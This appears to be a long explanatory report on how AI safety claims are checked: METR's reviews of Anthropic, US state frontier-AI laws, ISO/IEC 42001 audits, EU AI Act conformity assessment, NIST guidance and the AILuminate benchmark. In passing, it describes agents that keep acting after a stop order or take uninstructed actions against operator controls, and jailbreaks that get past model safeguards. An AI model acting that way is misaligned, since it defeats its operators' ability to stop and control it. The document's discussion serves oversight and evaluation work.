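With better access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

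However, readers could check less of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on questions where experts might disagree.

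Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. Cotra says investigators should instead publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the companies. OpenID's public logs serve a similar purpose, but they contain few secrets that a rival could use.

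Others doubt that METR can be a real check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority except what Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that such relationships could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

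METR's repeated public criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but it doesn't resolve the objection about authority. A factory in the Gujarat trial could not dismiss its assigned auditor after a bad report, whereas Anthropic entered into this arrangement voluntarily and could decline to renew it unless a law removed that option.

### American states let developers write the rules

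Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Under all three, large developers write their own safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks.

In *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the trade publication The Paypers explains that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most such reports and protects employees who raise concerns.

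These laws turn voluntary promises into something closer to self-certification with penalties. In California, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Employees can report broken promises that outsiders would not see. The fines are modest, though. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

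A bigger weakness is that the developer writes the requirements it will have to meet. Consider two possible promises about an agent with access to a company's servers:

We will log every action the agent takes, and a person will review each security alert within one hour.

The second promise is more useful to the public because an inspector could test it. It is also riskier for the developer, since a single late review would break it, so a cautious lawyer might well recommend the first. Regulators could counter this by specifying what a framework must contain and how precise it must be, without dictating every safety measure.

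Developers can also revise their frameworks as they learn more. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, but anyone comparing compliance across two years would need to know which version applied in each year.

The Illinois law goes further than the other two on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

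An auditor could ask for the alerts and review times behind the second promise and compare them with what the developer told the public. This would help detect false reports and selective evidence. But an audit against a developer's own framework can't show that the framework is adequate. A company could review every alert within an hour and still have set its alarms to miss the most dangerous behaviour.

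If developers choose and pay these auditors, as companies generally do for financial audits, the auditors will face the same pressure as those in Gujarat. Illinois could adapt the trial's remedies by assigning auditors to developers, paying them from a common fund and having a second team recheck part of their work. This would be cheap to administer because there are only a handful of large developers, but qualified assessors are scarce, so it could be hard to find a second team with no ties to the developer.

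Annual audits may also come too late for some changes. If a developer releases a new model in February and changes its monitoring in March, an auditor might not examine either until the following year. The state could reduce the delay by requiring developers to tell their auditor whenever they change a safeguard described in the framework, and letting the auditor test the new version immediately.

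## ISO certification and European conformity assessment

Annual audits like those in Illinois raise the question of who checks the auditors. ISO's standards come with an established system for checking them. European law has a separate system, which will soon apply to AI in hiring, border control and medical devices.

### Who writes, who audits and who checks the auditors

ISO and IEC write standards, but they don't audit anyone or issue certificates. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, usually a private firm. An accreditation body assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies review each other so that a certificate issued in one country has some credibility in another.

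| Job | Who does it | Rules for the job |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Committees of national delegations at ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC Directives |
| Auditing a company | A certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| Checking the certification body | An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom | ISO/IEC 17011 |

A certification body can operate without accreditation, so a hospital that receives a supplier's certificate should look for the names of both the certification body and the accreditation body.

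It should also check what the certificate is about. Take the two-second rule for stop orders. Three different things might conform to a standard:

- An organisation: the company has a procedure for investigating every failed stop order, and follows it.
- A product: a particular version of the runtime sends no tool call more than two seconds after a stop order.
- A test: the laboratory measured the delay in the way that a published method prescribes.

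Any of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, a laboratory may correctly measure a runtime that takes a minute to stop, and a company may diligently investigate hundreds of failures without preventing further ones.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a company

The AI management system that ISO/IEC 42001 requires consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which a company controls its AI work. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. For a company whose agent deletes old customer records, an auditor might ask questions like these:

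| Clause | Subject | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Which products and departments does the management system cover? |
| 5 | Leadership | Which senior manager is responsible for the agent? |
| 6 | Planning | How does the company assess the agent's risks and its effects on people? |
| 7 | Support | Do the staff who supervise the agent have suitable training? |
| 8 | Operation | Did the company carry out the risk assessments it had planned? |
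| 9 | Performance evaluation | What did the last internal audit find? |
| 10 | Improvement | What changed after the agent deleted the wrong records? |

An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, suppliers and information for users. A company compares its own measures with the list and writes a "statement of applicability", in which it records the controls it has chosen and justifies any it has left out. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls.

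The audit follows the same stages as audits of other management systems:

1. In stage 1, auditors read the company's documents, review the proposed scope and decide whether the company is ready.
2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to find out whether the company does what its documents describe.
3. The company corrects any major nonconformity, and the certification body verifies the correction. For a minor one, the certification body can accept a plan.
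4. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
5. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter visit, and the company needs a fuller audit every three years to renew its certificate.

These rules are general enough to cover a bakery's quality system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems. It covers what their audit teams must know about AI and how they should set the length of an audit. This should stop a certification body from sending someone who knows only factories to assess a company that trains models. But the company still chooses and pays its certification body, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial.

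### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate names the activities it covers, and a large company may seek one for a single department. It means that auditors found a working management system for those activities in the records they sampled. It doesn't give any model's error rate or safety test results. As with the Illinois audits, a new model might go unexamined for up to a year.

The certificate still has some value to a buyer. Test results for a model go out of date when its developer retrains it, but a company with good procedures will test the new version too. Buyers need both the certificate and the test results, because the certificate doesn't show how the current version performed.

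ISO and IEC are developing a separate series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. In 2025 they published Part 2, a technical specification that gives an overview of how to test AI systems. At the end of that year, their experts were still drafting parts on verification and validation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and systems that answer written prompts with text.

Shared methods could prevent disagreements like the one among the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes over one model's scores, but a hospital would still have to decide what failure rate to accept.

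### The Cruise crash as an audit finding

In October 2023, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath it. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) examines how the failures behind the crash would appear in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

They divided clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions and tried to answer them from public investigations. The evidence was sufficient to answer only 51. They recorded a nonconformity by Cruise for 50 of those and conformity for one.

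Cruise is therefore not an example of a company that conformed to the standard but had an unsafe car. It couldn't have held a certificate, because ISO and IEC published the standard two months after the crash. Public investigations also focus on what went wrong, so the 50 nonconformities don't describe the company as a whole.

The case is more useful for showing how little an audit finding reveals about a machine. Surve and colleagues give two findings in detail:

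| Clause | What went wrong | Finding | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4, communication | Disclosure after the crash | Major nonconformity | The company's management |
| 8.1, operational control | The decision to pull over | Major nonconformity | The car's decision-making software |

The two findings have the same severity, but only the second concerns how the car moves. The first calls for better disclosure rules, and the second for control software that keeps the car still when it doesn't know where a pedestrian is. A reader who saw only the clause numbers and severity couldn't tell which repair would protect pedestrians.

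If Cruise had conformed to clause 8.1, auditors would have seen evidence that it planned and controlled its work, including its testing. They would not have tested how a taxi responded to a dummy underneath it. Cruise's engineers could have followed an approved test plan exactly without anyone having considered that a person might end up under a taxi.

Surve and colleagues also invented a robot company, Meridian, and wrote a full set of internal documents for it. Meridian had an independent emergency stop and had validated its robots' stopping distances. But it did not monitor its AI models' performance in use, and the scope of its management system excluded its communication network, which carried stop messages to the robots.

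| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Conforms | 143 |
| Conforms, with an opportunity for improvement | 1 |
| Minor nonconformity | 8 |
| Major nonconformity | 7 |

Of the 159 questions, 127 concerned governance and 32 concerned a particular part of the robots or their supervision. Surve and colleagues then scored the 143 conforming answers from 0 to 4 on monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system, and called an average of at least 2.5 high assurance. Only 49 answers (34%) reached that level. Under four other scoring rules, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

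The example shows that a company can meet a requirement on paper with little evidence that the practice behind it is monitored or improving. The percentages don't show how often certified companies have weak safeguards. Meridian is fictional, the researchers chose the thresholds, and nobody checked whether a second assessor would give the same scores. Meridian also couldn't have obtained a certificate until it corrected its seven major nonconformities.

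### The European route, step by step

The EU's AI Act regulates individual AI systems as well as the companies that supply them. Of the systems it permits, "high-risk" ones face the strictest requirements. These are mainly AI systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I), and those with sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing (Annex III).

A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants would go through these steps:

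1. It establishes that the program is high-risk.
2. It builds the program to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also sets up a quality management system.
3. It may follow harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.
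4. It carries out a conformity assessment, either alone or with an outside assessor called a notified body.
5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the program in an EU database.
6. It monitors the program in use, and repeats the assessment if it makes a substantial modification.

Standards remain voluntary under this system. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, because a company can point to an accepted method instead of defending its own in detail. The European Commission stated in its 2025 request for standards that the presumption applies only to requirements covered by the standard, or the part of it, that the supplier followed. A supplier that followed a logging standard would still have to show by other means that its training data was suitable.

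### Internal control or a notified body

The Act calls assessment by the supplier "internal control." *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the procedure. Before the product goes on sale, and without outside review, the supplier verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation.

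A notified body is an organisation designated by a national authority to assess products under EU law. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the supplier's quality management system and technical documentation, and continues to check the quality system afterwards. It can obtain the data used for training and testing. If it is not satisfied with the supplier's tests, it must carry out suitable tests itself. It can demand access to the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

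The type of system determines which procedure applies:

| High-risk system | May the supplier use internal control? |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Yes, and no notified body takes part |
| Biometrics, including emotion recognition (Annex III, point 1) | Only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission |
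| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | The product's own law decides. If that law lets manufacturers who follow standards assess themselves, they must also have followed standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's requirements on the system |

The first row comes from the European Commission's *Article 43* and the second from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. The third reflects changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

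The label "high-risk" may therefore suggest more outside scrutiny than the law provides. A company that sells software for assessing asylum applications can approve it without a notified body, even though a mistake could send someone back to danger. Unlike a company that awards itself a badge, it faces inspection by public authorities after the product goes on sale. A supplier that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

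The emotion-recognition program that Autischer and colleagues assessed with a questionnaire falls under the biometrics category of the EU AI Act. The questionnaire isn't a harmonised standard, so the program's developers could not have relied on it to avoid assessment by a notified body. Autischer and colleagues also note that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't automatically mean compliance with the Act.

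### One standard so far

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing the harmonised standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, and are well behind schedule.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| June 2025 | It updates the request after CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
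| 8 July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard requested for the Act, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | They start to apply to AI in Annex I products |

The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated on 21 October 2026, puts the second deadline in August 2025. Slides from the Council of the EU put it in August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both for most of the standards. The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

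The emergency measures included a small group to finish six delayed drafts so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measures also allowed a draft to skip its final vote if it had already won approval in the public enquiry. Two weeks earlier, CEN and CENELEC had paused other new AI projects, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

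EN 18286, the first standard, covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, so it concerns how a supplier organises its work. That scope is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggested when it announced the standard with the words "This standard changes everything". Standards on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still in development in October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counted 18 published standards from JTC 21 in July 2026 and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

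The delay affects who will check biometric systems. A supplier may assess its own system through internal control only if it has applied standards for the requirements on the system itself, which EN 18286 doesn't cover. If the rules applied today, every supplier of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body. Each new standard that the Commission cites will bring more suppliers closer to self-assessment. The quality of those standards therefore matters especially to the public, because they will replace an outside assessment as well as guide engineers.

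The Digital Omnibus attributes the postponement partly to the missing standards and partly to slow preparations by national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem the late standards did not cause.

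The extra time may also be too short. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption. At that pace, a standard adopted in September 2027 might gain legal effect only when the rules for hiring software start to apply, which would leave suppliers no time to adapt.

Suppliers can also avoid the assessment for longer. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same program without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

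There may also be too few notified bodies at first. Under the Omnibus, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them, if a national authority has checked their independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

None of this covers the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. It points their developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

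### No second implementation required

Neither ISO nor the European standards bodies require independent implementations or an open test suite before adopting a standard. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* lists the European steps as a request from the Commission, drafting, public enquiry, a vote, publication and citation. At ISO, a standard passes its final ballot if two-thirds of the participating national members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

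According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that each standard is compatible with the Act's requirements before citing it. This review can reveal a missing legal requirement, but it doesn't show whether two companies would understand the text the same way.

The internet's rule arguably doesn't suit a management standard, because two companies' quality systems don't exchange messages. Companies also help draft the standard and can object to requirements they couldn't meet.

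Standards bodies could test a management standard's clarity by having two certification bodies audit the same company against the same draft, without conferring, and then comparing their findings. If one recorded a major nonconformity where the other found nothing wrong, the editors would know which clause to review. Disagreement is possible even before an audit starts. One analyst produced Surve and colleagues' 159 questions, and they acknowledge that someone else might divide the clauses differently.

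The internet's method of testing a standard with independent implementations would work almost unchanged for standards on system controls. Two teams could each build a logger from the ISO/IEC draft on logging and then try to merge their logs, which would test the draft's provisions on time zones in an afternoon. The whole exercise would take weeks, so it need not have delayed the standards programme, which is already more than a year late.

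### Paywalls, vague wording and crowded committees

People usually have to buy ISO and European standards, including EN 18286. Critics object that citizens shouldn't have to pay to read texts with legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice partly agreed in March 2024. It ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission should not have refused access to four of them, most of which concerned toys.

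Standards bodies reply that selling standards helps pay for drafting them. Free access would probably require public money, but the amount would be small compared with the cost of complying with the Act.

The price of a standard also affects testing. Internet protocol standards are free to read, so a volunteer who finds a fault can quote the relevant sentence in a bug report, and anyone can check it. Fewer people can check a paid standard, and copyright limits how much of its text an open test suite can reproduce. Outside work is still possible, since Surve and colleagues published their questions and rules.

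A second criticism is that the requirements are too vague to test. One reply is the argument of Bisconti and Galisai for leaving thresholds to each sector, which simple arithmetic supports. Suppose a standard required every diagnostic program to detect 90% of patients with a disease and to clear 90% of those without it:

| Share of patients with the disease | Share of the program's alarms that are correct |
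|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 69% |
| 1% | 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 8% |

The same program might be useful in a specialist clinic but a nuisance in mass screening. Under the proposal, a supplementary standard (a "profile") for clinical use could state the disease rates at which its thresholds apply.

Their answer is convincing about general standards, but it depends on someone writing the profiles. Until someone does, a supplier that uses internal control will choose its own threshold and decide whether it has met it. Bisconti and Galisai themselves warn that vague links between a standard and the law weaken the presumption of conformity and make lawsuits more likely.

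Critics also complain that industry dominates the committees. Large companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, which few charities or small firms can afford. The Commission was asked about the range of experts in JTC 21 and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC, and a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, followed. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

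The Council's slides mention a special task group to help under-represented groups take part in JTC 21. That should bring in more comments, but national standards bodies still cast the votes. In October 2026, the Commission also proposed a wider reform to make standardisation faster and give smaller companies more of a say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). SMEunited, which represents small firms, warns that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

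Speed and broad participation are hard to combine in standards drafting. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among JTC 21's hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules, as they tried to meet the Act's deadline without giving up technical quality or consensus. A small drafting group can finish a text sooner but is more likely to miss ambiguities. Publishing the drafts free of charge during the public enquiry, along with a few worked examples of systems that pass and fail, would let many more people look for ambiguities without adding meetings.

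## NIST and industry consortia: voluntary conformance

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the EU's conformity assessment for AI. NIST publishes voluntary guidance, and industry consortia test or approve AI products under their own rules. NIST also runs a demanding validation programme for cryptography, which helps show what a similar programme for AI would need.

### A framework with no pass mark

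NIST's best-known document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which NIST (2025) describes as voluntary. It groups an organisation's work under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists desirable outcomes under each.

One outcome under Manage that is relevant to the stop order is that the organisation has working mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to deactivate an AI system that isn't performing as intended. The framework gives no time limit, so a company could say it has achieved this whether its software cuts off an agent within two seconds or its staff have to telephone an engineer.

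The framework also lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. An organisation can write one profile of its current practices and another of its target practices, then work towards the target. This helps with planning, but two companies that have both reached their targets may have very different safeguards.

NIST does not certify organisations or products against the framework, according to Modulos, which sells AI governance software. Modulos warns that consultants who advertise "NIST AI RMF certification" are referring to private training certificates. It also notes that a Texas law, HB 149, lets companies cite alignment with the framework in their defence. A Texas court may therefore have to decide whether a company followed the framework closely enough, although the framework was not written for that purpose.

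### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) explains the work under each:

- **Industry-led standards:** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works to keep the United States influential in international standards bodies.
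- **Community-led protocols:** NIST looks for barriers to interoperability between agents, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects.
- **Research:** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security evaluations to inform protocol designers and help consumers compare products.

NIST began by asking for comments on agent security and on a paper about identity and authorisation. It also planned meetings about the obstacles to using AI in particular sectors. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* reports that one CAISI project covers healthcare, financial services and education.

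NIST's later documents use different names. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Some of NIST's publications since the launch deal directly with agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity and permissions. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including agents, and of defences against them. Common terms should make future test reports easier to compare.

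The guidance closest to the stop order is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. It gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, such as validating the systems that monitor them and shutting down undesired activity. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or controls set by their operator. An agent that kept deleting records after an order to stop would probably qualify, although two testers might disagree about how many records make the action "significant".

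None of these publications sets up a conformance test or a certificate. The security evaluations planned under the third pillar could eventually become the basis for either, but someone would first have to write requirements for the products to meet.

### Better measurements, but nothing to conform to

Much of NIST's other AI work concerns how to run evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented findings on the reliability of agents, which an average score can hide.

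A companion report, AI 800-3, addresses the uncertainty in benchmark scores. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate both how capable each AI model is and how hard each question is. When NIST applied this method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks, it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This would help a buyer judge whether a two-point lead is meaningful, but not decide what score is high enough.

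NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment, combining several tests to suit its goals. The flexibility makes sense because a hospital and a bank need to know different things, but it also means that two companies could both report a completed "TEVV-Athlon" without running any of the same tests.

*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a newer NIST draft, covers how to evaluate uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. This question is closer to catastrophic risk, and NIST has asked for comments by 22 February.

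Other governments are working on similar guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from NAAIMES (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), a network of institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States. The document does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards or evaluations of agents (NAAIMES, 2026), so it is of limited help to someone who wants to test whether an agent can be tricked into ignoring a stop order.

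Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House has separately finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but not whether its developer has met a requirement to control it.

NIST has also started to test models itself. In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer their models. Because the data stays secret, a model can't have memorised the answers. NIST plans to publish each eligible model's name and scores, along with the uncertainty in those scores.

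AITE began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST warns that results may not carry over to other data and that they aren't an approval or endorsement of any product. AITE therefore provides independent testing but doesn't require conformance, and its first tasks don't concern safety.

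It may be too early for NIST to do more. GovCIO Media quotes Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, as saying that the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems when agents arrived. A certificate based on immature methods could mislead buyers more than no certificate would.

### Where NIST does validate products

Since 1995, NIST and its Canadian partner have validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they rely on cryptography to protect sensitive information. Suppliers therefore have a strong commercial reason to seek validation, though no law requires them to.

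Before a module can be validated, the algorithms in it have to pass tests of their own:

1. An accredited laboratory tells NIST's server which algorithms and options the product supports.
2. The server sends back test vectors, which are inputs chosen for those algorithms.
3. The product calculates an output for each input, and the laboratory returns the results.
4. The server compares the results with the correct ones.
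5. If everything matches, NIST adds the implementation to a public list, with its version and the environment in which it ran.

SHA-256, a widely used algorithm, turns a message into a 256-bit fingerprint. For the message "abc", encoded in ASCII, the fingerprint starts with ba7816bf and ends with f20015ad. Every correct implementation produces the same fingerprint, so the test oracle only has to compare two strings.

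NIST also uses tests that feed each output back in as part of the next input. For SHA-256, the product performs 100,000 calculations this way and reports its current result at 100 checkpoints. An error in any calculation will almost certainly change every later result, so checking the 100 reported results is enough to test all 100,000 calculations.

A supplier can have its own laboratory accredited to run the algorithm tests. NIST's server reduces the risk by generating the inputs and checking the answers, but it can't detect which program produced those answers. Accreditation still matters because a dishonest supplier could send the inputs to a free, correct library and return that library's answers.

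Validating a whole module takes more judgement. An independent laboratory examines its design, documentation and self-tests, and at higher security levels its physical protection. At the top level, a device must erase its secrets when it detects an attempt to break into it. The supplier chooses and pays the laboratory, as factories did in Gujarat, but the government programme reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. The public list shows whether each certificate is active, historical or revoked.

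NIST reported that in the programme's early years, 48% of modules and 27% of algorithm implementations submitted for testing had security flaws, which their suppliers then corrected. No one knows how many of those flaws the suppliers would have found without the testing, but the figures are good evidence that competent engineers make mistakes that fixed tests can catch.

Exact answers are less useful for testing cryptography that depends on chance. In 2017 researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips generated RSA keys. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, and the chips chose theirs from a much smaller set than they should have, so attackers could break some keys with far less computation. Each number was a real prime, so a tester who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Certified products,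 including ones validated under NIST's programme, contained the flaw, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

This case resembles testing AI behaviour more closely than SHA-256 does, because a tester has to look at many outputs to find the fault. A product can also match every expected answer and still be unsafe because its algorithm is unsafe, as Dual_EC_DRBG showed.

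Updates are also a problem because a certificate covers only particular versions of a module. A security fix can leave the product outside the certificate until the new version is reviewed, and some customers then have to choose between the validated version and the safer one. Certifying an AI model that changes every month would raise this problem constantly.

NIST could adapt the programme to test parts of an agent runtime that have fixed correct answers, such as which stop messages it accepts, but not to test whether the model obeys a rule against finding another way to finish the job.

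### AILuminate: grades from hidden questions

MLCommons runs speed tests for AI hardware and also tests model behaviour, which is harder. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. AILuminate developed from the trial version for which MLCommons wrote its template for documenting safety tests.

AILuminate covers twelve hazards:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
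| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice (for example on health or law) |

The first full version had 24,000 prompts in English. Developers could practise on half of them, while MLCommons kept the other 12,000 hidden for official grades. A written standard describes which answers violate the rules for each hazard, and several AI models together judge whether an answer breaks them.

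The grades depend mostly on a comparison with a reference system, based on small models whose weights anyone can download. Suppose the reference gives 240 violating answers to the hidden prompts. The thresholds would then be:

| Grade | Rule | Violations out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | 12 to 119 |
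| Good | From half to one and a half times the rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | Up to three times the rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times the rate | More than 720 |

A "Good" model in this example might give 300 violating answers. Some buyers would find that unacceptable, but they can infer from the grade that the model is roughly as safe on these prompts as the reference. If MLCommons later replaced the reference with one that gave only 120 violating answers, a model that gave 100 would drop from Very Good to Good without having changed.

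The threshold for Excellent is absolute, but it is hard to tell whether a model meets it. If the judges wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, they would be expected to find 12 violations by a perfect model, just enough for it to miss the grade. Each hazard also has only about 1,000 prompts, so even a model with no violations has a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, three times the 0.1% threshold. Across all 12,000 prompts, a tester could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1% only if there were six or fewer violations.

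These bounds also hold only if the prompts represent real use. The original benchmark consists of single questions and doesn't test agents or determined attackers. In October 2025, MLCommons published a draft benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and found that jailbreaks lowered the share of safe answers from text models by about 20 percentage points on average. A buyer whose chatbot the public will use should therefore give the jailbreak results considerable weight.

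AILuminate is still one of the few industry programmes that test safety-related behaviour and publish graded results. Its grades are better for comparing models under stated conditions than for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

### C2PA: who signed this picture?

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a specification for recording where a photo, video or other file came from. These records, called Content Credentials, can include whether a camera or an AI model produced a picture and whether someone later cropped it. The product that makes the record adds a digital signature so that others can detect later tampering.

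C2PA opened its conformance programme in 2025. Products that create these records and products that check them can apply, as can certification authorities, the organisations that issue signing certificates. The evidence varies with the claim:

| Claim about a camera app | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Its records have the correct form and valid signatures | Sample files |
| It protects its signing key from theft | The supplier's account of its security design, which the programme reviews |
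| The pictures it signs show real events | None, because the programme doesn't assess this |

A product also receives an assurance level, which reflects how well it protects its keys and the process that creates the records. In September 2025 Google announced that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones had reached Level 2, the highest level at the time. The phone's security hardware protects the keys, so they are much harder to steal than keys stored in an ordinary file.

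Approval has practical effects through C2PA's trust list, which names the accepted certification authorities:

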